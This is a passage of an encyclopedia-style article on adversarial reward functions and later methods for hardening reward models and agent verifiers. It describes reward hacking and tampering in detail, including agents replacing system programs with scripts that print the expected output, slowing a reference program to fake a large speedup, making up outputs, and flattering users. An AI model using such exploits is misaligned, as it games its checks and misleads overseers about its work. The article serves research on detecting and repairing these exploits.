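# Adversarial Reward Functions: Making the Reward Checker an Agent That Hunts for Exploits

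## Reward hacking and the 2016 proposal

An adversarial reward function is a proposed safeguard for machine learning systems that learn by earning a score. A fixed rule ordinarily computes that score. The proposal would turn the rule into an agent that searches for cases that earn a high score but that a human would reject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggested this in one paragraph of a long discussion of accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that poor design can produce. The paper was written by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI.

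These systems use reinforcement learning. At each step, a learner takes an action in its environment, such as a motor movement, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines the learner's objective as choosing actions that maximise either average reward or a total in which later rewards count for less.

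The reward function is whatever produces that number. In a video game it may be a few lines of code that read the score. For a chatbot it is often a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human judgements to predict how good an answer is. For a coding agent it is often a verifier, a program such as a set of tests that checks whether the agent completed its task. Each of these is a proxy for what the designer wanted, and training responds only to the reward it produces. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend and would reject.

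Amodei and colleagues explain reward hacking with a fictional robot that cleans offices. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no messes, it can shut its eyes, cover a spill with something opaque, or hide from people who might point out new kinds of mess. If the designer instead rewards it for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes in order to clean them. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real case, in which an agent played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, despite catching fire, hitting other boats, and never finishing the race.

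Amodei and colleagues argue that such cases have general causes beyond careless design, which makes them a subject for research. A cleaning robot sees only part of the office, so its designer has to reward a partial measure of cleanliness. Complicated systems contain more bugs, and capable learners have more ways to exploit them. Abstract goals often require a neural network to recognise success, and carefully chosen inputs can fool neural networks. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so once a learner optimises it hard (Goodhart's law). For example, a robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain. Some measures also reinforce themselves, as when an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type and so makes them more popular. Finally, a physical device has to compute the reward, so a learner that can gain access to the device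 can interfere with it.

Reward hacking persists. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a public record of safety tests run by the security startup Gray Swan, reports that AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs for the best model and 62.8% for the worst.

### What the authors proposed

The proposal starts from an imbalance between the learner and the reward function. Training pushes the learner towards any flaw in the function that yields reward, which in effect makes the learner the function's adversary, but the function is "a static object" that cannot respond to attempts to game it. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games that shows how this can go. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Over time, the agent's performance according to the reward model rose while its actual game score fell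 sharply.

Amodei and colleagues suggest that a reward function would be much harder to fool if it could "take actions to explore the environment". They give one concrete instance, which breaks down into four steps:

1. The learner claims that some scenario is worth high reward.
2. The reward agent, or checker, searches for scenarios of this kind that a human would reject.
3. A human judges what the checker has found and gives it a label.
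4. Someone corrects the reward function in line with the label.

The fourth step, correcting the reward, is only implied. Amodei and colleagues describe just the search and the human's low label, but without a correction the learner would keep earning the same reward. Leike and colleagues included this step two years later. They proposed training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model, having the user review the failures, and adding the reviewed cases to the model's training data. They noted that even if this fixed the problem, it might require too much human feedback to be practical.

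In an invented example, a cleaning robot's reward function scores camera images from 0 to 1. A mopped floor scores 0.90 because mopping leaves faint streaks. A coffee spill hidden under a rug scores 0.95 because the image shows neither spill nor streaks. The robot therefore scores slightly higher by dragging rugs over spills than by mopping. The checker, exploring the same office, finds the covered spill and shows it to a human, who lifts the rug and scores the scene 0.1. After the correction, the function also gives the covered spill about 0.1, so mopping scores about 0.80 higher than hiding the mess.

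Let $r(x)$ be the reward function's score in scenario $x$, and $h(x)$ the score a human would give after examining it properly (this notation is not the paper's). The checker searches for scenarios where $r(x) - h(x)$ is large; for the rug, the gap is 0.85. It can compute $r$ as often as it needs to, but each value of $h$ takes up a person's time, so it has to predict reasonably well which scenarios a human would reject before requesting a score. The correction also has to generalise, because if it penalises only this rug in this corner, the robot can switch to newspaper.

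### Whose claim?

The paper's wording leaves the first step ambiguous. The checker looks for scenarios that "the ML system claimed were high reward", which could mean either the learner's own estimate of how much reward a scenario will bring, which many learners compute to plan, or the score that the reward function actually gives.

The robot's estimate of a reward can differ from the score the reward function would actually give. Suppose the robot's estimate for hiding a spill is 0.95, but the function would give 0.1. The estimate is wrong, further training will correct it, and the reward function needs no repair. If the function would instead give 0.95 for a trick the robot has never tried, a checker that uses only the robot's estimates may miss the trick, while one that queries the function directly can find it before the robot does. Although the grammar of the proposal's sentence favours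 the robot's estimate, the proposal's purpose is to make the reward function hard to fool, which favours the function's score.

Later work took the second reading, and two papers from 2025 use tests that don't depend on the learner's own expectations. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, an attack succeeds when the reward model gives the worse of two answers the higher score. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, the attacker earns a point for each wrong reasoning step that the reward model accepts as correct.

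### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

Amodei and colleagues call their idea "reminiscent" of generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images and other data that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had introduced two years earlier. The method trains two neural networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, say a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator $D$ looks at a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Formally the two play the game

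$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives forgeries a probability near 0. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise the total and updating the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game's optimum is reached when the generator reproduces the real data distribution exactly and the discriminator assigns every sample a probability of ½.

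In the 2016 proposal, the checker resembles the generator in a generative adversarial network, since it looks for inputs that a scorer gets wrong. The reward function resembles the discriminator, which improves by learning from its errors. But the network's training program can label its samples automatically, because it knows which ones it generated, whereas a person has to judge what the checker finds. The goals also differ, since Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a good generator and it does not matter to them that the discriminator ends up guessing. A reward function that guessed would be useless, because the proposal aims to produce a scorer that can tell good from bad.

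The proposal also requires the checker to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the learner. The checker needs some advantage because any exploit that only the learner can find will stay open, and a learner that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to give it up. The paper does not explain what the subtle sense is. The checker might have a larger network, more time, or access to the reward function's internals. It might also have an easier job, since pointing out a hidden spill takes less skill than cleaning an office. Later work on debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, is relevant to this question. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that two networks trained against each other are hard to keep in balance. A generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator may collapse into producing the same few outputs, and a discriminator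 that easily rejects everything early on gives the generator almost nothing to learn from.

Amodei and colleagues extend the idea to any system whose parts have different training objectives and check one another. A learner paired with a checker is the simplest such system.

### Other suggestions on the same list

Adversarial reward functions are the first of ten suggestions, and a few of the others are easy to confuse with them. The closest is counterexample resistance, which applies when a learned part of the system, such as a reward model, is vulnerable to inputs that make neural networks err. It uses existing defences, such as training the network on those inputs, and needs no agent exploring the environment. The authors add that it can address only some reward hacking. The robot pouring away bleach, for example, exploits the designer's choice of the wrong measure rather than an error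 in a neural network.

Multiple rewards means combining several reward functions, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. The learner then has to fool more functions at once, but they can all remain static, and one trick may fool them all, just as hiding something under a rug hides it from two cameras as well as one.

Trip wires are weaknesses that designers plant on purpose and monitor, so that they can stop a learner that exploits one. They reveal whether a learner is inclined to cheat, but they don't fix the unplanned weaknesses. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it, and do something less obvious. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) similarly embeds detectable hacks in terminal and coding tasks, so that a program can count how often models use them.

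Unlike the checker, reward pretraining fixes the reward function before the learner starts. This prevents the learner from influencing the reward function but also rules out correcting it later.

### Gaming and tampering

The term reward hacking covers two problems that need different fixes. Leike and colleagues call it reward gaming when the reward function wrongly gives a high score to undesired behaviour, and reward tampering when the learner interferes with the process that computes the score. The boat circling its lagoon was reward gaming, since the game counted its points correctly. A learner would be tampering if it used a known bug in Super Mario World, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, to give itself a higher score.

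Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, further divide tampering into altering the reward function itself, including the feedback that trains it, and corrupting the information that the function receives. Their example of corrupted input is a self-driving car that discovers a GPS bug, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The robot that shuts its eyes is similar, because its reward function is intact and correctly applies its rule to a black image. Everitt and colleagues treat corrupted input as a special case of gaming, and they count it as tampering only when the learner pushes the relation between the world and the observation beyond its intended range. Turning one's head is within that range, taping a picture over the lens is outside it, and putting a rug over the coffee spill could be classified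 as either.

A checker that searches for exploits helps mainly with gaming, because its findings are repaired by changing the function's scores, and this works only while those scores reach the learner. Once a learner has replaced the function or overwritten the register that holds the reward, a more accurate function makes no difference. Leike and colleagues accordingly write that a better reward model can in principle solve gaming, and that tampering may call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback. Everitt and colleagues look for learners that gain nothing by tampering, for instance because they judge future outcomes by their present reward function. Corrupted input falls between gaming and tampering. Labels could train the function to give a black image a low score, which would deal with a robot that closes its eyes. But if the function receives only the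 latest image, no number of labels will enable it to distinguish a clean room from a perfect photograph of one taped over the lens. A function that receives the full record of actions and observations could in principle detect the robot taping the photograph there. A checker might also find a way to rewrite the reward code, but an engineer would have to patch that flaw because labels cannot fix it.

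### What the paper left open

The 2016 paper contains no algorithm for an adversarial reward function and no experiments on one. The authors do not specify what the checker would earn for finding a bad case, how many cases a human would have to label, or how the reward function would learn from the labels. They do propose experiments on reward hacking in general, using richer versions of the "delusion box", an environment in which a learner can distort its perception so that it appears to receive high reward. They called their suggestions "preliminary" and thought fully solving the problem would be very difficult.

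## Finding answers that a reward model scores too highly

Developers train a chatbot's reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, together with a human judgement of which answer is better. The model $R$ gives each answer a score, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Developers then train the chatbot, which is the policy here, to write answers that score highly, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

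The human judgements used to train a reward model cover only a small part of what a policy might write. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* traces much reward hacking to answers outside that part, where the scores are unreliable. Most strange text still scores badly, but an optimiser can find exceptions. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that random strings averaged −3.4 on a reward model that topped a public ranking, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. When they trained a model to search for high scores, without requiring the text to make sense, it produced gibberish that averaged as much as 43.8.

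Errors that score answers too highly do particular harm. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain access-control decisions, a task where they could compute each explanation's accuracy exactly. One of their scoring rules gave credit for citing enough features to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to add irrelevant features, in one case citing eight when only three mattered. Its score under the rule ended at 0.94, while its true accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Random scoring errors only weakened the training signal.

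### Asking people about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) implements something close to the 2016 proposal, for agents that move around simulated worlds. Its method, ReQueST, first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, then uses those predictions to construct imagined behaviour that the current reward model scores as highly as possible. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent acts on the learned rewards only after this process ends.

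In one test, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap in the upper right corner. The first demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model extrapolated that continuing past the goal was better still, so the first high-scoring behaviours that ReQueST constructed were in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, and the behaviours it constructed later clustered inside the goal. Agents trained with ReQueST never entered the trap, whereas methods that collected labels only on behaviour the agent had carried out produced agents that failed 75% of the time.

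ReQueST also searches for behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, for novel behaviour, and for behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree. On the map, leaving out the search for high scores did not hurt accuracy as long as the other three remained, so the result does not show that hunting for exploits was essential. The search also has to stay realistic. In a car-racing game, unconstrained optimisation produced sequences too strange to interpret, and the method worked best when it kept to behaviour that was possible under its model of the game.

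The users in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used paid contractors instead, who watched short clips of an agent collecting apples and drew a curve of how much reward each moment deserved. They drew 500 curves for random behaviour and then 200 for behaviour that the reward model scored especially high or low. Drawing the curves took about 10 hours of work, although collecting the data for the simulator took another 160.

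In one version of the task, the distance between two blocks set the reward, so an agent could tamper with the reward by moving them. A conventional learner pushed the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. The contractors marked approaching the blocks as bad, and only agents trained with ReQueST could do the task. Labels can therefore discourage tampering that a person can see, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways that people cannot recognise.

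### Replacing the human label with a second reward model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* credits the 2016 paper with the idea of adversarial reward models but calls that paper's reliance on human annotators expensive and difficult. Its method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model instead. When the reward model under attack, $R_1$, scores an answer highly and the second model, $R_2$, gives it a very low score, Adv-RM assumes that $R_1$ is wrong.

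The attacker is a language model that starts as an ordinary chatbot and learns by reinforcement learning. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ it earns

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the ordinary chatbot's answers to that prompt. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments. $C$ is a penalty of size 25 that makes falling short of the threshold worse than passing it.

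Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. An answer that scores 1.2 on $R_1$ and −1.5 on $R_2$ earns 1.2 + 15 = 16.2, while one that scores 1.0 and 0.9 earns 1.0 − 9 = −8.0. Their $R_1$ scores are close, so nearly all the difference comes from $R_2$. An answer that scores −0.3 on $R_1$ earns −25.3 regardless of its $R_2$ score. The large weight discourages the attacker from producing answers that both models rate well but to different degrees. With $\lambda$ at 1, an answer that scores 4.0 and 1.5 would earn 2.5, nearly as much as the 2.7 for the first answer. With $\lambda$ at 10, it earns −11. In a simulated setting that used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, weighting the two models equally cut the attack success rate from 93% to 16%.

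A filter then keeps the clearest cases. $R_1$ must score the answer above the threshold, and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. If the values followed a bell curve, about one ordinary answer in forty would reach that level. Each answer that passes becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair, and the preferred half is an ordinary answer to the same prompt with an above-average score. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the final chatbot worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers resemble one another.

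The filter matters because disagreement predicts quality poorly in ordinary cases. The correlation between the two was −0.05 among the chatbot's normal answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was far larger.

Human judges confirmed that many of the exploits were real. For each of three leading reward models of the time, they compared about 50 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each answer. They agreed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation. The rates below 100% suggest that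 some automatic labels are wrong, since any answer that $R_2$ underrates can enter the training data as a bad example.

The repair experiments used smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. Chatbots trained on the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, but their best performance was only slightly better. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Language models judged these chatbots, and such judges can also miss exploits. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one such judge confirmed only 24% of attacks, while humans confirmed 83%.

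### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM cannot find a mistake that $R_1$ and $R_2$ both make. If both give a flattering falsehood a score of 1.5, the attacker's reward is 1.5 − 15 = −13.5, so training steers it away from an exploit it should report.

More reward models would not solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all the models that produce them, unless some outside evidence or further assumption is available. In a simple version of their model, the score from judge $j$ is

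$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ an error that every judge shares, and $u_j$ an error peculiar to one judge. If two judges both give 1.5, the answer may deserve 1.5, or it may deserve −0.5 and benefit from a shared error of 2. The scores are identical either way.

Averaging over $J$ judges leaves an error with variance $\text{Var}(c) + \text{Var}(u)/J$, where $c$ is the error the judges share and $u$ is each judge's individual error. If $\text{Var}(c)$ is 0.25 and $\text{Var}(u)$ is 0.75, the total variance is 1.0 with one judge, 0.625 with two, and about 0.26 with a hundred. Adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.25.

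*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because the models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators scored a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Late in training, the score the group gave kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

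### Detecting exploits inside the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector, called the Auditor. A reward model computes thousands of internal values and reduces them to one score, so a good answer and an exploit can receive the same score even though their internal values differ. The Auditor therefore reads the internal values and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine.

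The Auditor trains against a Hacker, a language model whose reward is $R + 0.5 \log A$, minus a penalty for drifting from ordinary language. Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $A$ is the probability the Auditor assigns to the answer being genuine. An answer with $A = 1$ keeps its full score, while one with $A = 0.1$ loses about 1.15 points. This trains the Hacker to produce answers that score highly and also escape detection.

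The Auditor learns to tell genuine answers from exploits using examples of both. The genuine examples are preferred answers from the original human data, checked against measures specific to the task. To find exploits, the researchers multiply two quantities for each of the Hacker's answers. The first is how far the answer outscores the human-preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. The second is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two directions in the model's internal values, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers score 1, 2 and 4, so the first quantity is 2. A similarity of 0.9 gives a product of 0.2, which suggests an exceptionally good answer, while a similarity of 0.1 gives 1.8, which suggests an exploit.

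Either side could become too strong for the other, as in generative adversarial networks. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates. After that, it updates only when its average estimate for the Hacker's recent answers rises above 0.5, which means the Hacker is fooling it. The Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of past Auditors, so it cannot exploit momentary weaknesses. The Auditor also trains on a store of old exploits so it does not forget them.

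In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed and a new policy trains on the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ makes the gate stricter. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits that all had high scores. The genuine answers had a mean score of 0.91 and a mean $A$ of 0.89, and the exploits 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a typical genuine answer keeps $0.91 \times 0.89^2 \approx 0.72$ and a typical exploit $0.89 \times 0.21^2 \approx 0.04$. The raw scores differ by 2%; after gating, the genuine answer earns about 18 times as much. The gate makes sense only for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.

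The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, including Beigi and colleagues' own run of Adv-RM. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means writing code that exploits visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Problems solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
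| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to shared errors, since reward models trained on similar data tend to overrate the same flattery. The fourth row separates the effect of the Hacker's discoveries from the Auditor's. Retraining on those discoveries helped somewhat more than Adv-RM, and most of the further drop in code gaming came from the gate. Even so, the gated policy gamed its tests almost five times as often as the model had before RLHF.

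An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit does not reliably recognise another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Auditors trained on sycophancy and on excessive length scored 0.75 to 0.77 on each other's exploits. Scores for transfer to or from code gaming were only 0.55 to 0.62. Gating with a sycophancy Auditor cut code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas gating with an Auditor trained on code gaming cut it to 19.6%. Exploits spread more easily than the ability to recognise them. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although sycophancy was not rewarded.

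The method needs access to the reward model's internals and assumes that the reward model does not change during training. The authors add that it may miss failures that point in the same internal direction as human preferences, or that are caused by flaws in the preference data. For example, if annotators preferred flattery, the method would treat it as genuine quality.

### Attacks that the training did not include

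Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied reward models alongside the models that rank search results. They edited answers that humans had already rejected until those answers outscored the preferred ones. No new human judgement is needed to tell which answer is worse, as long as the edits do not improve the rejected one. A separate attack inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and counted as successful if the score rose.

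The researchers then trained reward models on several kinds of attack at once. The success rate of simple edits to letters and words fell from 93.3% to 62.7%, and that of word swaps chosen using the reward model's own gradients fell from 95.3% to 64.7%. Inserted sentences had worked 2.33% of the time and now worked 0.03% of the time. But swaps suggested by a separate language model still worked 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%. These rates come from a generous search of up to 512 rounds with 256 candidates each, and successful attacks needed more edits after this training. Training on a single kind of attack often gave little protection against the others, and no method stopped any attack completely.

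The partial repair still helped in RLHF. Policies trained on the hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point. In one comparison, a language model judged their answers better in 46.1% of cases and worse in 39.9%. Adv-RM had also made training steadier and improved quality modestly.

### How close these methods come to the 2016 design

| Method | Who searches | Who labels | Does the checker learn while the policy trains? |
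|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 proposal | A reward agent exploring the environment | A human | Not specified, though it should respond to the learner |
| ReQueST | An optimiser using a learned simulator | A human, simulated at first | No |
| Adv-RM | A language model trained as an attacker | A second reward model | No |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | The Hacker | Earlier human preferences and a formula | No |

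Researchers have reproduced the search part most fully. In Adv-RM, the attacker's advantage came from its goal rather than its size, which is one answer to what it might mean for a checker to be "more powerful" than the learner. The attacker started from the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot as the learner, yet it found exploits in a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of Adv-RM's attacks on the three leading reward models, compared with 18% to 24% of the attacks produced by training an ordinary policy against those models for too long.

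These methods differ most from the proposal in how they label exploits. ReQueST relies on new human judgements, while the two later methods avoid them by assuming that a particular pattern of scores or internal values indicates an exploit. This makes the search practical for large language models, but the checker can find only exploits that fit the pattern.

None of the three methods keeps learning while the final policy trains. Beigi and colleagues criticise a retrained reward model as a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around, but their own Auditor is also fixed at that stage. They argue that it can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a Hacker trying to evade it. The weak transfer to new kinds of exploit suggests this may not always hold.

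*EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the policy and the model that writes its marking criteria together. At every training step, the policy writes answers, the second model writes sets of criteria, and a judge scores each answer under each set. The policy is rewarded for scoring well, and the second model for criteria that separate better answers from worse ones. The criteria therefore keep changing, but the second model isn't trained to look for exploits that a human would reject. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on the same error, and recommends tying the process to outside preferences or to rigorous adversarial competition.

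## Repairing task verifiers by attacking them

An AI agent's work on a computer usually produces something a program can inspect, such as a file, a running service or a code change. Developers therefore tend to grade agents with verifiers, programs that can check thousands of attempts during training without anyone reading them. A verifier checks for the traces that finished work normally leaves, but an agent can sometimes leave those traces without doing the work.

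One task in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The verifier runs the standard program that lists a display's resolutions and checks its output for the right three. Some agents replaced that program with a script that prints the expected text, and earned full reward without configuring a display. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that other agents passed the same task with fake software packages or a fake process. Checking that the listing program is genuine would not stop either of those exploits.

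The example comes from an audit of five benchmarks, which are collections of tasks for comparing models. Three leading models of the time tried to pass each verifier without solving the task or seeing the verifier's code. A language model judged whether each passing attempt was an exploit, and the researchers found no errors when they checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand. The audit collected 3,632 exploits, from which Zhong and colleagues first counted 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) revises this to 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. The total fell because the earlier count included 108 tasks twice that the benchmarks share. The entire rise in hackable tasks came from Terminal Bench and its relatives, where the number went from 85 to 171.

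*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the exploits into overlapping categories. In 2,243 of them, the agent's solution passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071, the agent made up the expected output. In others, the agent read the answers or the verifier's code, or replaced system programs.

The number of exploitable tasks found depends on the attacker. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks that ask for a fix to a real software bug. On 22.4% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Wrong fixes that pass the tests can also end up in training data. Rajan checked 873 passing attempts that had been used to train an open coding agent, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong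 fixes.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues give three language-model agents separate jobs and repeat three steps:

1. **Attack.** The hacker tries to earn full reward without solving the task. It gets up to three tries and can read the record of its earlier failures.
2. **Patch.** The fixer studies the successful attack and edits the verifier to reject it.
3. **Validate.** The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

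The loop ends when all three tries fail or after ten rounds. As in Adv-RM, each repaired version becomes the next target, but here the repair involves editing code instead of retraining a network.

The solver is needed because a verifier that rejects everything cannot be hacked either. In the experiment on KernelBench, whose tasks ask for GPU programs that give correct results faster than a reference program, the researchers saved time by replacing the solver with a stored solution. The fixer then blocked a standard way of submitting custom GPU code, which the task instructions demonstrate. The stored solution kept passing because it did not use this method. By the end, the verifier rejected every honest program by Gemini 3.1 Pro, although 98% had passed before. The pass rate returned to 98% only after the researchers showed the fixer these failures and had it relax two of its defences.

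Two additions help the loop find more exploits. The first lets the hacker read the verifier's code. On one task, the hacker noticed that the speed score was the reference program's running time divided by its own, so it slowed the reference down and earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers that could not read the code never found this exploit in 49 attempts. The second addition is a shared pool of patches. All the KernelBench tasks use the same grading code, so a patch made for one can protect the rest. The final verifier for the first task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none of its own. The pool also spread mistakes. One fixer noticed the blocked submission method and restored it, but the next update from the pool overwrote the correction.

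Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the results with stronger models. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 133 attacks based on publicly reported exploits. With both the pool and access to the code, the attack success rate fell from 62% to 0%. It fell to 6% with the pool alone, 2% with access to the code alone, and only 52% with neither. However, the researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the verifier, so no attacker had a chance to adapt to the repairs.

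The loop did less well on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which cover many kinds of command-line work and share less grading code. The success rate of published exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks Gemini 3.1 Pro devised itself fell from 39% to 17%. The pass rate for honest solutions also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. A language model had acted as solver, but this didn't prevent the drop because an edit needs to let only one honest attempt through. On a task about debugging a statistical model, new checks caught faked results but also rejected solutions that had legitimately changed the quantity being optimised.

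Some verifiers cannot be repaired because they do not receive the information they would need, as with the photograph taped over the robot's lens. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container this leaves the same state as an ordinary deletion.

### A separate verifier and three gates

The eight published exploits for Terminal Bench all interfere with something the verifier relies on, such as the program that runs its tests. Zeng and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier one, remove most opportunities for such interference before the loop begins. They run a reference solution, record which files it changes, and use these to list the expected outputs. When an agent finishes, only the listed files go to a fresh sandbox that the agent cannot access, and the verifier runs there. The first list is deliberately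 broad, and the fixer can later shorten it as well as edit the verifier.

Each proposed repair must then pass three gates. First, a reviewing model rejects edits that weaken real checks or change what the task requires. Next, the new verifier must accept every stored solution known to be honest. Finally, a solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier must complete the task from the original instructions. If a repair fails at any gate, the fixer receives the reason and tries again.

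The last gate catches faulty repairs that the stored solutions miss. On a task to build an image classifier, one repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the fresh solver then wrote a valid program that depended on a file missing from the shortened list. The gate rejected the repair, and the fixer put the file back while keeping the new defences.

Rajan's results support running the code at this stage instead of asking a model whether a repair works. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct solution, so adding them would have penalized honest work. In a run that didn't check tests against the correct solution, a judging model reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one. Tests can work under stricter conditions, though. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes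 in one training set, Rajan obtained a test that accepts the correct fix and rejects the wrong one.

### Weaker models against stronger attackers

Zeng and colleagues call their goal weak-to-strong hardening, in which a model available today prepares verifiers for more capable future models. GPT-5.6-Luna ran the loop for up to 15 rounds on Terminal Bench, and then the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made new attacks on the resulting verifiers. The table shows the percentage of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 tasks.

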